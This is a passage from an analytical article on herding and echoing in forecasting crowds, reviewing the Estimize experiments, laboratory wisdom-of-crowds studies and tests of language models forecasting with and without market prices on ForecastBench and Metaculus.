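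The editors could only say yes or no, which hid most of what they knew. Had they published probabilities, the third editor would have said 57% with her contrary source and 88% with a favourable one, and the fourth editor could have told from the number which source she had. Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour generally converges on the correct one. If each forecaster updated perfectly on all the earlier forecasts, the latest forecast would contain everyone's evidence, and a user should take it alone instead of averaging it with the older ones.

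Forecasting sites are probably somewhere between these two cases. After 100 people have pooled their signals about the vote share, the next person's signal should get a weight of only 1/101. If it is one point higher than the pooled estimate, the best new estimate is about 0.01 points higher, and a site that rounds to a tenth of a point will show no change. The next visitor can't tell whether that person had a new signal or did no research. A bot that submits the crowd's exact number behaves like the fourth editor even on a site that accepts more precise forecasts.

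### Taking the shared estimate back out

The simplest remedy is to collect forecasts before anyone can see the others. In Banerjee's model, people who don't yet know their place in the queue may all agree to stop the first few from watching anyone else. Metaculus similarly hides its community prediction on new questions. The stock-forecasting site Estimize began hiding forecasts in November 2015, after experiments described in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) found that independent forecasts gave a more accurate consensus. But a site can't hide a market price for the same event elsewhere. Hiding the crowd's forecast also makes individual forecasts worse, which matters to anyone who uses them singly.

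An aggregator can sometimes repair the damage afterwards. In the vote-share example, suppose it knows the crowd estimate and knows that every forecaster gave it a weight of 10/11. The average report is then

average report = (10/11) × crowd estimate + (1/11) × average signal,

and rearranging gives

average signal = 11 × average report − 10 × crowd estimate.

This recovers the exact average of the 100 signals, which has an error variance of 0.010. For example, if the crowd estimate is 40% and the average report is 40.2%, the signals averaged 42.2%.

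The calculation multiplies small mistakes. If rounding makes the average report 0.1 points too high, the recovered signal is 1.1 points too high. Correcting with the wrong weight can be worse than not correcting. If the forecasters gave the crowd a weight of 0.8 and the aggregator assumes 10/11, the corrected estimate has an error variance of 0.19, compared with 0.064 for the plain average. If they gave the crowd a weight of 1, the average report equals the crowd estimate, and any research they did cannot be recovered from it.

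Aggregators rarely know either the weight or the shared estimate. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, get around this by asking each person for their own best estimate and their guess at the average estimate of everyone else. Someone who has only the shared information expects others to give the same estimate. Someone with private information expects others to be closer to the shared estimate, because many of them lack that information. The gap between the two averages therefore shows whether private information is raising or lowering people's estimates. The method, called pivoting, moves the crowd's average further in that direction.

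Rilling sets out the model behind it. A proportion p of the crowd has private information and gives it a weight w, and the rest report the shared estimate. If F is the average of people's own estimates and G is the average of their guesses about others, the ideal correction for a large crowd is

F + (F − G) / (pw).

Suppose the shared estimate of the party's vote is 40%, while the private information, averaged over everyone who has it, points to 44%. Half the crowd has private information and gives it half the weight, so pw = 0.25. These people report 42% on average and the others report 40%, so F = 41%. The informed half expect the others to average 40.5% and the uninformed half expect 40%, so G = 40.25%. The ideal correction adds (F − G)/pw to F, which gives 41 + 0.75/0.25 = 44%.

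An aggregator that doesn't know p or w can use a fixed multiple of F − G instead. Palley and Soll's cautious version, the minimal pivot, adds the gap once, which gives 41.75% here. Rilling's neutral pivot adds it twice and gives 42.5%. He proves that, in a large crowd, two is the largest multiple whose expected squared error never exceeds that of the simple average, whatever p and w are. On data from twelve experiments, in which people estimated things such as calories, grocery prices and basketball results, the neutral pivot beat the simple average in all twelve, and in eight it was the most accurate of the methods he compared. The gain varied widely, with the typical error falling from 0.319 to 0.238 on one set of general knowledge questions but only from 0.434 to 0.431 on one round of a basketball tournament.

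Those were panels of people answering both questions, and a forecasting site full of copying bots would be a much harder case. Suppose 90% of the crowd reports the shared 40%, and the other 10% have private information pointing to 44%, with the same weight of one half. Then F is 40.2% and G is 40.01%. The minimal pivot gives 40.4% and the neutral pivot 40.6%, so both leave most of the private information unused. The ideal correction gives 44%, but it multiplies the gap between F and G by 20, so an error of 0.1 points in G would shift the answer by two points. If everyone copies, F equals G and there is nothing to correct.

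An aggregator could also try to remove copies, for instance by dropping any forecast within half a percentage point of the market price. This would remove the copying system's 36% on the budget, but also the researching system's 36%, which was real evidence for the price. Developers would also learn to add a little noise to their copies. If the aggregator can get records of what each system read before it answered, it could use them to drop forecasts more fairly.

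### Polls and markets

A forecasting poll counts every forecast it receives, including echoes. In a market, a forecaster whose forecast matches the price has no reason to trade. If the budget contract costs 36 cents and a bot's forecast is 36%, its expected profit from buying or selling is zero, so ninety such bots don't move the price. If the dissenting system then finds the rule about the second vote and starts buying, the bots don't hold the price at 36 cents the way ninety copied forecasts hold down a poll's median.

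This protection covers only copies of the market's own price. A bot that believes a price from another market will trade when the two differ. If one market prices the budget at 36% and a second prices it at 45%, the bot sells in the second until the prices are close. Its sales improve the second price if traders in the first market were better informed, and make it worse if traders in the second were. Either way, a user who later averages the two prices is partly averaging the first market with itself. Traders who buy just because a price has been rising can also move a market without adding information.

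Markets also need someone to do the research. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) shows that a price can't reflect everything traders could learn if learning it costs money. In the model, informed traders pay to learn something about an asset's return, and uninformed traders look only at the price. When the informed traders learn good news they buy, the price rises, and the uninformed traders learn part of the news for free. If the price revealed all of it, nobody would pay for research. But then the price would reveal nothing, and research would become profitable again. The market can settle only if something else also moves the price and partly hides what the informed traders know. In the model, this is random variation in the asset's supply. The price then stays slightly wrong, so informed traders can profit enough from correcting it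 to cover the cost of their research.

Suppose it costs the dissenting system $200 to study the standing orders and the history of second votes. If the research is right, each contract bought at 36 cents is worth 45 cents on average, so the system needs to buy more than 2,200 contracts at about 36 cents to cover its costs. If the price jumps to 45 cents after its first small purchase, everyone else gets the information and the system loses nearly all of the $200.

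In this model, bots that only read the price are uninformed traders, if they trade at all. If many forecasters stopped doing research and read the price instead, the price would become less accurate, and the remaining researchers' profits would grow until some of the others found it worthwhile to resume research. The model also implies that cheaper research makes prices more informative, so automated forecasters that do real research at low cost could improve the prices that others copy.

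A poll that pays for individual accuracy has no such correction. As its crowd forecast improves, copying it becomes more rewarding and research becomes less so, even though the forecast depends on research. One alternative is to pay each forecaster for how much it improves the average, so that a bot that exactly copies the average of the others earns nothing. A bot could still earn something by copying one unusually good forecaster, and the payments would be very noisy, because a single forecast only slightly changes an average of 100 forecasts.

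## Studies of people who could see the consensus

Experiments strongly support one half of the theory, that people who see others' forecasts usually become more accurate. Whether the group's average forecast then gets worse varies more from study to study.

### The Estimize experiments

Estimize is a website where anyone can forecast a company's quarterly earnings per share. In *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, Zhi Da and Xing Huang analysed the site's activity logs from March 2012 to March 2015, covering 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements. About a third of the users were finance professionals, and the rest included students and people in other industries. Each announcement had a page with every user's forecast and the current consensus, which was the average of users' latest forecasts. The logs record whether a user spent more than five seconds on that page before forecasting.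 For a typical announcement, 36% of forecasts came from users who had done so.

Users who looked at the consensus came about 0.7 cents closer to the actual earnings than users who didn't. When Da and Huang compared forecasts by the same person, the benefit shrank to about 0.3 cents, so much of the original difference came from who chose to look.

The consensus was less accurate when more people had looked at it. Da and Huang estimate that if everyone had looked, it would have missed by 3.8 cents more than if nobody had, a large effect given that the median miss was three cents. But this may be because companies with unpredictable earnings attract more page views. When Da and Huang measured Estimize's error relative to that of Wall Street analysts on the same announcement, the difference fell to about 0.8 cents.

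They also split the forecasts for each announcement by whether the user had looked, and the average of those who hadn't was closer to the truth 59% of the time. This comparison isn't fair either, because most users hadn't looked, and a larger group tends to have a more accurate average.

A randomised experiment in 2015 avoided both problems. For randomly chosen stocks, Estimize hid its consensus and all other users' forecasts from randomly chosen "blind" users. Da and Huang matched each blind forecast with the nearest one in time from a user who could see everything, to form two equal-sized groups for each of 103 announcements. Individual blind forecasts were less accurate by about 0.2 cents, but their average was more accurate than the other group's in 62 of the 103 cases.

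The article reports a p-value below 0.0001 for that result, meaning that if the averages were equally good, it would happen by luck less than once in 10,000 tries. An ordinary binomial test gives about 0.02, which is decent evidence but much weaker. However, everyone could still see the Wall Street consensus, so the blind users were only partly independent. Hiding every shared number might have had a larger effect.

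Counting wins doesn't measure how much accuracy the group gained. In the first 13 announcements, which were a pilot, blind users could revise their forecasts as soon as the page was unlocked, so the errors before and after can be compared. The average of their blind forecasts beat the average of their revised ones ten times, lost twice and tied once. But the median improvement was only a tenth of a cent, and one loss of 2.9 cents, on the drug company Gilead, offset nearly all the gains. The published errors add up to $2.98 per share for both sets of averages, so the pilot doesn't show that the blind averages were more accurate overall.

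### How individuals improve while the average gets worse

Da and Huang explain the opposite effects with an identity:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of their average + variance of their forecasts.

Suppose a party wins 41% of the vote after two forecasters predicted 40% and 44%. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. Their average forecast, 42%, has a squared error of 1, and the variance of the forecasts is 4. If both forecasters instead move to 43% before the vote, each has a squared error of 4. The average individual error falls from 5 to 4, but the error of the average forecast rises from 1 to 4 because the variance is now zero and there are no opposite errors to cancel.

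The same thing happened in the pilot. For 10 of the 13 stocks the revised forecasts were individually more accurate, but they were less diverse. Da and Huang estimate that users put about half as much weight on their own information once they saw the consensus.

Most users were still overconfident, giving their private information more weight than would have made their own forecasts most accurate. In the main data, the excess was about 74% for users who hadn't looked at the consensus and about 18% for those who had. The average forecast would probably have lost more accuracy if users had been better at maximising their own scores, and Da and Huang suggest that overconfidence may be one reason Estimize forecasts better than Wall Street.

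Early mistakes also lasted longer when more people looked at the page. Da and Huang measured users' influence by tracking who viewed whose forecasts, and found that some users had much more influence than others. Influence had no clear relation to accuracy. When influential users raised their forecasts on a day when the company's stock fell, the final consensus tended to become less accurate.

After Estimize began hiding forecasts for everyone, its consensus beat Wall Street's 64.1% of the time, compared with 56.7% on the same stocks before the experiments. Other things may have changed on the site over those months. The gain was smallest for announcements with more than 30 forecasts, where it could have been due to chance. This counts slightly against the theory, which predicts that larger crowds lose more when their members share an error.

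### Laboratory groups that did not get worse

The best-known experiment on this subject, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), found a weaker result than its title suggests. It put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. Each student gave five successive estimates for each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country registered in 2006. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. The students sat in separate cubicles and earned money only for accuracy, so they had nothing to gain by agreeing with each other.

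When students saw others' estimates, their own converged and they became more confident. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, which made the range a less reliable guide for an outsider. But the error of the group's collective estimate fell slightly, according to a footnote, so by the identity above, the average individual must have become more accurate.

Lorenz and colleagues attribute the slight improvement to an accident of their questions. A few people guessed far too high, which pulled up the ordinary average. The researchers therefore judged the group by its geometric mean, which is less affected by very large guesses. On the murder question, the truth was 198, the average first guess was 838, and the geometric mean was 174. Students who saw the ordinary average raised their guesses, and this moved the geometric mean up toward the truth.

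*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) argues that groups can improve when people see each other's answers. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, gives a fuller account of the experiment. In it, 1,360 online participants estimated things like the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph wearing hats. They answered once on their own and then revised twice. Between rounds, most of them saw the average answer of the people they were connected to in a network of 40. Everyone in a decentralised network had the same number of connections, while in a centralised network one randomly chosen person had many more than the others. A control group revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

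In the decentralised networks, individual error fell by 23%. The error of the group's average fell by 10%, and the error of its median fell by 12%. In the control group, individual error fell by only 3%, and the group's average didn't improve significantly.

The groups seem to have improved because people with accurate first guesses mostly kept them while others moved toward their neighbours, which gave the accurate guesses more influence on the average. Accurate people changed their answers less even after Becker accounted for how far each person's guess was from their neighbours' average. The groups in which this tendency was strongest also improved the most.

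The centralised networks didn't reliably improve or worsen. Their results depended on the person in the middle. When that person's first guess pulled the group toward the truth, the error of the group's average fell by 43%, and when it pulled the group away, the error rose by 19%.

### What differs between the designs

The findings of the two laboratory studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Lorenz and colleagues found no significant change in collective error and emphasised the loss of diversity. Becker argues that their experiment was too small to detect an improvement like the one he found in decentralised networks.

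Estimize is harder to reconcile, and one reason may be when its users saw the consensus. In the laboratory, everyone wrote down an independent estimate before seeing anyone else's, so the first averages people saw already included a guess from each person. An ordinary Estimize user could look at the consensus before forming any view, and the user's own information might then never have reached the group.

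| Study | Own estimate first? | Individual error after seeing others | Error of the group's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, main experiment | Not required | Lower | Higher in 62 of 103 cases |
| *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, pilot | Yes | Lower for 10 of 13 stocks | Higher for 10 of 13 stocks, but the same in total |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Yes | Lower | No significant change |
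| Becker and colleagues, decentralised networks | Yes | 23% lower | 10% lower |

The order of the steps can't be the whole explanation, because users in the Estimize pilot also made a forecast before they saw the consensus. The differences in that pilot were too small to support much of a conclusion.

The vote-share example in the previous section also left out the mechanism that Becker found, because it assumed that the forecasters were equally good and all gave the crowd the same weight. If the better forecasters hold on to their own estimates, exchanging answers partly weights people by skill. An organisation with records of past accuracy could apply such weights itself, without showing anyone the consensus.

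### Later reanalyses

In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) found that the effect of centralisation depends on the estimates people start with. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including experiments by Lorenz and Becker. Groups did better with some people having extra influence when the first guesses included a few enormous ones, and with equal influence when the guesses were spread more evenly.

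To see why, suppose a jar contains 1,000 sweets. Nine people guess 900 and one guesses 10,000, so their average is 1,810. Now suppose one randomly chosen person has extra influence, so the group's answer is one third that person's guess and two thirds the average. Nine times out of ten, the chosen person guessed 900 and the answer improves to about 1,507. One time in ten, the chosen person guessed 10,000 and the answer rises to 4,540.

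Probabilities can't go above 100%, so this effect can do much less to improve a crowd's forecast of whether a budget will pass. Becker's results don't depend entirely on it, since just over half of his trials used percentage questions, whose answers weren't consistently skewed in one direction. But estimating how many people in a photograph wear hats is quite different from forecasting an event. Almaatouq and colleagues also note that they studied only numerical estimates of non-negative quantities.

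The benefit to individuals is much more consistent. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reanalysed six datasets containing 2,236 cases of a group answering a question. People's estimates became more similar in 90% of the cases. People who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, and in most settings this was true even when their group's average got worse. The exception was centralised networks, where people who revised in a group that got worse were about as likely to improve as to get worse.

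Even the most accurate people tended to benefit from seeing the consensus, although the data grouped people by accuracy only into rough quarters, so this finding may not tell us much about real experts. A forecaster who cares only about their own score therefore has good reason to look at the consensus, regardless of how this affects the group.

### Financial analysts

Professional analysts routinely see each other's earnings forecasts, and researchers have studied decades of them. Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001) explain why the mean of those forecasts gives too much weight to shared information. Every analyst uses the company's public statements, so averaging doesn't reduce the influence of those statements. If only one of twenty analysts has found something out, it affects only that analyst's forecast, and averaging divides its influence by twenty.

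Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) report that analysts move their earnings forecasts away from the consensus, which economists call anti-herding. An analyst who is privately a little more optimistic than the others publishes a forecast that is much more optimistic. As a sign of this, when a forecast is above the consensus, actual earnings fall short of that forecast more often than not.

Da and Huang also found that Estimize users as a whole gave their private information about 22% more weight than was best for their own accuracy. They note that Chen and Jiang (2006) found a similar figure for brokerage analysts. Forecasters may do this because the rewards for standing out can be larger than the penalties for being wrong. Estimize's points system rewards correct bold forecasts, but it also penalises bold mistakes heavily.

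Forecasters can easily anti-herd while their average still overweights shared information, because the best weight for one forecaster is far from the best weight for the group. If everyone in the vote-share example doubled the weight on their own signal, from 1/11 to 2/11, they would be anti-herding. The error variance of their average would fall from 0.083 to 0.067, which is still nearly seven times what it would be if they ignored the crowd.

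A test for herding among individual forecasters therefore can't establish whether their average uses shared information properly. Analysts can all depart too far from the consensus and still produce a mean that gives too much weight to what everyone knows.

### What carries over to software

The identity linking individual error, group error and variance is arithmetic, so it holds for programs as well as people. The earlier result that averaging can't remove an error shared by every forecast also holds for both.

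Psychologists distinguish between agreeing with a group to avoid its disapproval and agreeing because the group probably knows something. In a 1955 experiment that Becker describes, people conformed much less when they were anonymous than when they could see each other, but they still conformed. Unlike a human forecaster, an automated one has no career to protect, though its developer may be competing for a prize. But removing social pressure wouldn't stop convergence. The Zurich students' estimates converged even though they had almost no reason to conform except that the others might be right.

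Software may lack some of the human habits that protect the accuracy of the average. Estimize users trusted their own information too much, which kept some of it in the consensus. Training a program to maximise its accuracy would tend to remove that overconfidence. Becker's groups improved because people with good first guesses revised less, and a program may not be able to tell when its guess is good. Most Estimize forecasts also came from people who hadn't opened the page, whereas a program can check the market price on every question with almost no effort.

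A market price that every program reads is like the person in the middle of a centralised network. In *Following the crowd*, from the Mendoza College of Business, Da described the extreme case, in which everyone copies one influential user exactly and the consensus becomes identical to that user's forecast. A market price is usually a much better source than one random participant, so a group of programs that follow it will often be accurate.

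One advantage of testing software is that researchers can run the same program with and without the price, and it carries nothing over from one run to the other. Da and Huang were studying people, so they had to match each blind user with a different person who could see the page, or ask the same person twice and accept that the second answer would depend on the first.

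## Experiments with models: showing the price, or training toward it

Since ForecastBench's first round in July 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute has given its own models the same questions with and without the market price, which it calls the freeze value. Models that see the price give forecasts closer to it, and their scores improve. It is less clear that developers should tune a model to agree with the crowd. In a live tournament, a prompt that Metaculus had chosen for its agreement with the crowd did worse than the original prompt.

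### The same model with and without the price

In early results from Karger and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, was given a prompt that set out steps for reasoning. On 76 market questions, its Brier score was 0.133 without the freeze value and 0.107 with it. On dataset questions, where the freeze value was a recent value from a data series rather than a forecast, it scored 0.138 both times. The improvement in its overall score therefore came from the market questions. Even with the price, it did worse on those questions than the median forecast of the general public, which scored 0.089.

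This comparison probably overstates how much the price helped, because ForecastBench was still using its temporary rule for unresolved market questions, which rewarded agreement with the crowd.

The same scoring rule makes an odd result about news harder to interpret. On the full set of 1,000 questions, three models made the top ten both with the freeze value alone and with the freeze value plus news articles. All three did worse on market questions when they also had the news. GPT-4o's Brier score went from 0.069 to 0.084, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.078 to 0.101, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.106 to 0.111. The articles may have misled the models. They may also have drawn the models away from a number that was used as the correct answer for many of the questions, in which case some of the lost accuracy wasn't real. However, GPT-4o did slightly better with news on the 76 market questions that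 people also answered.

Two reanalyses from 2026 avoid the problem by using only resolved questions. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* examines 46 combinations of model and prompt from the July 2024 round, each run with and without the freeze value. Across the 17 base models used, seeing the price brought forecasts a median of 7.7 percentage points closer to it and lowered the Brier score by a median of 0.033. Forecasts moved closer to the price and Brier scores fell for every base model.

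This is strong evidence about those models on those questions, but weaker evidence about models in general, because all 17 families answered questions from a single round. If prices happened to be unusually accurate that month, every family would have benefited from seeing them. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the paper is an unreviewed analysis by a group that builds forecasting systems.

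Dominus used a larger dataset, published up to August 2026, with 2,916 matched pairs from 30 runs. Scores were higher with the price than without it in 29 of the 30 runs. The median gain was 15.66 points on ForecastBench's 100-point index, where answering 50% to everything earns 50 points. The median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it.

Both reanalyses found that showing models the price improved their scores, but by different amounts. Converted back to the Brier scale, Dominus's medians are about 0.235 without the price and 0.102 with it, so the price improved the typical score by about 0.13. That is four times the median improvement in the July 2024 pairs. The analyses cover different questions, and one takes a median over model families while the other takes it over runs, without defining a run. The models in the larger set may also have had less information about the events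 in their questions, since ForecastBench's baseline models have no search tools. Neither analysis tests this, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

### Models that would have done better by copying

Dominus also found that models shown the price still scored worse than the price itself. Submitting the freeze value unchanged would have earned 70.93 points, compared with the models' 68.1. In the July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, while the best of 130 configurations, which had the price in its prompt, scored 0.100.

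These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much weight the models put on the price. Suppose a model's final forecast is a weighted average of the price and the forecast it would have made alone, and that its disagreements with the price contain no information. The amount by which its Brier score exceeds the price's is then proportional to the square of the weight on its own forecast. On Dominus's medians, this excess falls from about 0.151 without the price to 0.017 with it. The square root of 0.017/0.151 is about 0.34, so the models behaved roughly as if they gave two-thirds of the weight to the price and one-third to their own forecasts.

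If the models had nothing to add to the market price, they should have given it all the weight. A typical model in these runs was an imperfect echo because it relied heavily on the price but not completely, and it would probably have scored better by copying the price exactly.

### What the pairs can and can't show

The model, the questions and the rest of the prompt are the same in both halves of a pair, so the average difference between the answers must come from the freeze value and its short explanation. Easier questions or outcomes memorised in training can't explain the difference, because they would help both halves. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single pair is weak evidence, but this randomness largely averages out over thousands of pairs.

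The pairs can't show whether a model copied the price or updated sensibly on it, because moving from a poor forecast toward a good one improves the Brier score in either case. ForecastBench's prompts also contain only real prices, so the runs can't show whether a model would notice a wrong one.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* found no sign that models that saw the price also stopped using information of their own, mainly because they had almost none to begin with.

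ForecastBench runs only its own models both with and without the price. Dominus points out that the outside teams' entries have no matching run without it. Several of those entries are near the top of the leaderboard, and nobody outside the teams can compare their forecasts with and without the price.

### A private clue beside public data

Echoing does harm when a forecaster has private information and doesn't use it. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) tested how strongly two OpenAI models respond to such information when they also have public data. The main result was that the newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, responded about 6% less than GPT-5.2 to a private estimate of a company's earnings. The experiment doesn't show that market data crowds out private information.

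Shimao took 50 cases from 2017 to 2021, each containing one American company's public accounts at one point in time, with its name and the dates removed. The models had to forecast the company's next earnings surprise, which is the difference between its reported earnings and analysts' forecasts, in standardised units. Every prompt included a fictional note from an independent research group. The note's forecast was −0.8 in one version and +0.8 in the other, with a stated typical error of 0.7.

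The response is the change in the model's forecast divided by the change in the note. If the forecast rises by 1.2 when the note rises by 1.6, the response is 0.75. Shimao measured it with the accounts alone, then with the accounts plus the company's past stock returns (52 weekly and 60 daily figures). Each model answered each version three times, for a total of 1,200 calls.

| Public data in the prompt | GPT-5.2's response | GPT-6.1 Sol's response | Difference |
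| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts only | 0.705 | 0.684 | 3% smaller |
| Accounts and past returns | 0.749 | 0.707 | 6% smaller |

The 6% figure compares two models that both had the returns. Adding the returns made both models respond more strongly to the private note, though the increase was smaller for GPT-6.1 Sol. If the public market data had crowded out the note, the responses in the second row would be lower than those in the first.

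Neither model received a current market price or anyone else's forecast of the same earnings. Past returns are public information, but a forecaster can't echo them the way it can echo a 36% price for the budget.

### How much should the clue count?

A smaller response to private information isn't necessarily a mistake. The earlier formula for weighting a system's own research against the price applies to the note too. With P as the variance left after studying the public data, and 0.7² = 0.49 as the note's error variance, the best weight is

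P / (P + 0.49).

If P is 1, the note should get a weight of 0.67. If better analysis of the public data reduces P to 0.5, the weight should fall to 0.51. A forecaster that learns more from public data should therefore give the same note less weight.

Shimao checked that the models could do this when the structure of the problem was clear. In an artificial exercise, public observations had a known relationship to the outcome. The best weight on the private estimate was 0.67 with no informative public observations, 0.52 with two and 0.24 with twelve. Both models matched these weights almost exactly.

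With real company data they did something else. By the same formula, GPT-5.2's increase from 0.705 to 0.749 would mean that P had risen from about 1.17 to 1.46, as if the extra data had left the model less certain about earnings. Other checks also suggest that the models weren't extracting much from the returns:

- In 20 earlier cases, Shimao replaced the company-specific part of the returns with another company's and didn't tell the models. Most of the difference between the models remained.
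- A separate statistical forecast of the 50 earnings surprises was no more accurate with the company's price history than without it.

The statistical forecast had a mean squared error of about 4.8. If that fairly measures the uncertainty left by the public data, the best weight on the note is about 0.91, and both models gave the note too little weight. This is only a rough guide, because a few very large surprises can dominate a mean squared error, but it weakens the argument that GPT-6.1 Sol responded less because it had already learned more.

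GPT-6.1 Sol adjusted more to the note's stated reliability than GPT-5.2 did. When Shimao doubled the note's stated error in the 20 earlier cases, GPT-6.1 Sol's response fell by 0.31 and GPT-5.2's by 0.20. The formula gives a fall of about 0.32 from a starting weight between 0.70 and 0.75. GPT-6.1 Sol's weaker response in the main experiment therefore wasn't simply a failure to read the note.

Another part of the paper does add current market information to a forecast, using statistical models instead of language models. Shimao forecast earnings surprises for 58,807 company-quarters with a limited model and a richer one that used longer histories. Adding the current share price, the company's market value and the latest monthly return reduced the limited model's squared error by 0.60% and the richer model's by 0.14%, so the market data helped less when the forecaster had already done more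 analysis. The same effect may partly explain the ForecastBench gains, since a model that improves greatly when given the price must have forecast poorly without it.

### Choosing prompts by agreement with the crowd

A developer can also make a model more like the crowd without ever showing it the crowd's forecast. Metaculus tried this by using agreement with its community prediction to choose prompts. *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (christian and Wilson, 2025) describes the procedure. Metaculus selected yes/no questions that were still open and had more than 15 forecasters, then put 112 in a training set and 230 in a test set. A news service supplied recent articles on each question. The optimiser then worked as follows:

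1. It started from the prompt that Metaculus already used for its own tournament bots.
2. It researched forecasting advice online and wrote 25 new prompts.
3. It ran every prompt on the training questions and scored the forecasts.
4. It altered and combined the five best prompts to make another 25, using the model's reasoning on its worst questions as a guide.
5. It repeated this until it had tried 100 prompts, and ran the best few on the test questions.

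Because the questions were still open, there were no outcomes to score against. Metaculus instead used an expected score that treats the community prediction as the true probability. If the community prediction is c and the bot's forecast is p, the score is

100 × [c(log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c)(log₂(1 − p) + 1)].

A forecast of 50% always scores zero, and the score is highest when p equals c. If the community prediction for the budget is 36%, a forecast of 36% scores 5.7 and the dissenting system's 45% scores 3.3. But if the true chance is 45%, the expected score ranks the two forecasts in the wrong order, because under the same logarithmic formula scored against outcomes, the system's 45% would average 0.7 and the crowd's 36% would average −1.7.

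As christian and Wilson acknowledge, this measure penalises a bot for predicting better than the community. They chose it for its speed and lower noise, and they argue that a bot able to maximise it could replace most forecasting platforms. This is reasonable for a weak bot, since moving much closer to a good crowd forecast usually makes the bot more accurate. But as the bot's errors approach the size of the crowd's, more of any further gain in its score comes from learning to reproduce the crowd's errors.

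The best optimised prompts had these scores on the test questions:

| Model | Original prompt | Best optimised prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 18.1 |

The community prediction would have scored 38.8, so even the improved bots were far from reproducing the crowd. The smallest and weakest model gained the most. GPT-4.1's gain was less certain, because the 90% confidence intervals for its two scores overlap. DeepSeek-R1 didn't gain. The prompts that worked best for GPT-4.1 told it to argue both sides of a question before answering. They also helped OpenAI's o4-mini but not DeepSeek-R1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

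### The live tournament

Metaculus then ran GPT-4.1 with the optimised prompt and with the baseline prompt in its Fall 2025 tournament, which scored bots against real outcomes. The optimised prompt averaged +2.76 points per question and the baseline +4.71, over about 350 questions. Metaculus published a second part of the prompt analysis in May 2026.

The ranking reversed, but luck could be part of the reason. For a gap of 1.95 points over 350 questions to be at least twice its standard error, the per-question difference between the two bots' scores would need a standard deviation below about 18 points. Single questions can cause much larger swings, and another bot lost 80 points on one question because of a mistake about units. Still, the result shows that a higher score against the crowd didn't guarantee a higher score against actual outcomes.

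Metaculus has suggested several other explanations but hasn't tested them. One is that some community predictions were out of date. The questions could have been open for up to a year and a half, and people may not have updated their forecasts. A bot that had just read the latest news could then lose points for responding to it correctly. Another is that even an up-to-date community prediction is an opinion about the outcome, so a prompt can get better at matching it without getting better at forecasting events.

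The questions also differed. The optimiser used only yes/no questions that had attracted a fair number of forecasters, while the tournament included numerical and multiple-choice questions. A prompt that works well on yes/no questions may do badly on the others.

Another possibility is that the optimiser judged each prompt by a single answer per question, whereas Metaculus's tournament bots normally average five. Suppose one prompt gives steady answers with a shared error, and another gives scattered answers that are closer to the truth on average:

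| | Squared shared error | Variance between answers | Total for one answer | Total for the average of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady prompt | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.0104 |
| Scattered prompt | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The optimiser would choose the steady prompt, but the scattered one would win the tournament. If this happened at Metaculus, the crowd would not be the cause of the reversal. Metaculus could test this by scoring both prompts against the community prediction again, using averages of five answers.

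Surveys of bot makers are inconclusive. Among the winners of the Fall 2025 tournament, those who tested their bots against the community prediction tended to score lower (correlation −0.32, p = 0.08). The Spring 2026 survey, *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, found a positive correlation instead (+0.17, p = 0.32). Either result could be due to chance.

### Using the crowd to filter training data

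Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples. For instance, a developer could have the model write many forecasts, with its reasoning, for questions that have already resolved. The developer could then keep the forecasts that beat the crowd's Brier score and train the model to produce more like them.

Training only on forecasts that beat the crowd would make the model overconfident. Suppose the crowd's 36% is calibrated, and half the model's forecasts are 45% and half are 27%. The developer keeps the 45% forecasts when the event happens and the 27% forecasts when it doesn't. Since the event happens 36% of the time, the average forecast in the training data is 0.36 × 45% + 0.64 × 27% = 33.5%, which is below the calibrated 36%. If the forecasts are instead 30 points above and below the crowd's, the average falls to 27.6%.

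The developer could also limit the damage by discarding any forecast more than, say, 15 points from the crowd's. In this example, the average would then be at least 31.8%. Averaging each remaining forecast with the crowd's before training would halve the error again.

But the filter also removes some of the most useful examples. Suppose the parliament's clerk confirms the rule about the second vote, and the model correctly raises its forecast to 60% while the crowd is still at 36%. The expected gain over the crowd is 0.24², or 0.0576, which is about seven times the gain from a correct forecast of 45%. The developer discards this example whatever the outcome, because the model's forecast is 24 points from the crowd's.

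Other developers have trained models on outcomes without using the crowd as a target. Mantic, a forecasting company, fine-tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. In a test on past Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where answering 50% earns zero. But a better score could come from closer agreement with the crowd or from useful disagreement with it. A developer could learn more by training two copies of a model on the same outcomes, showing market prices to only one, and then comparing them on new questions without prices.

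## Echoing on live benchmarks: ForecastBench and Metaculus

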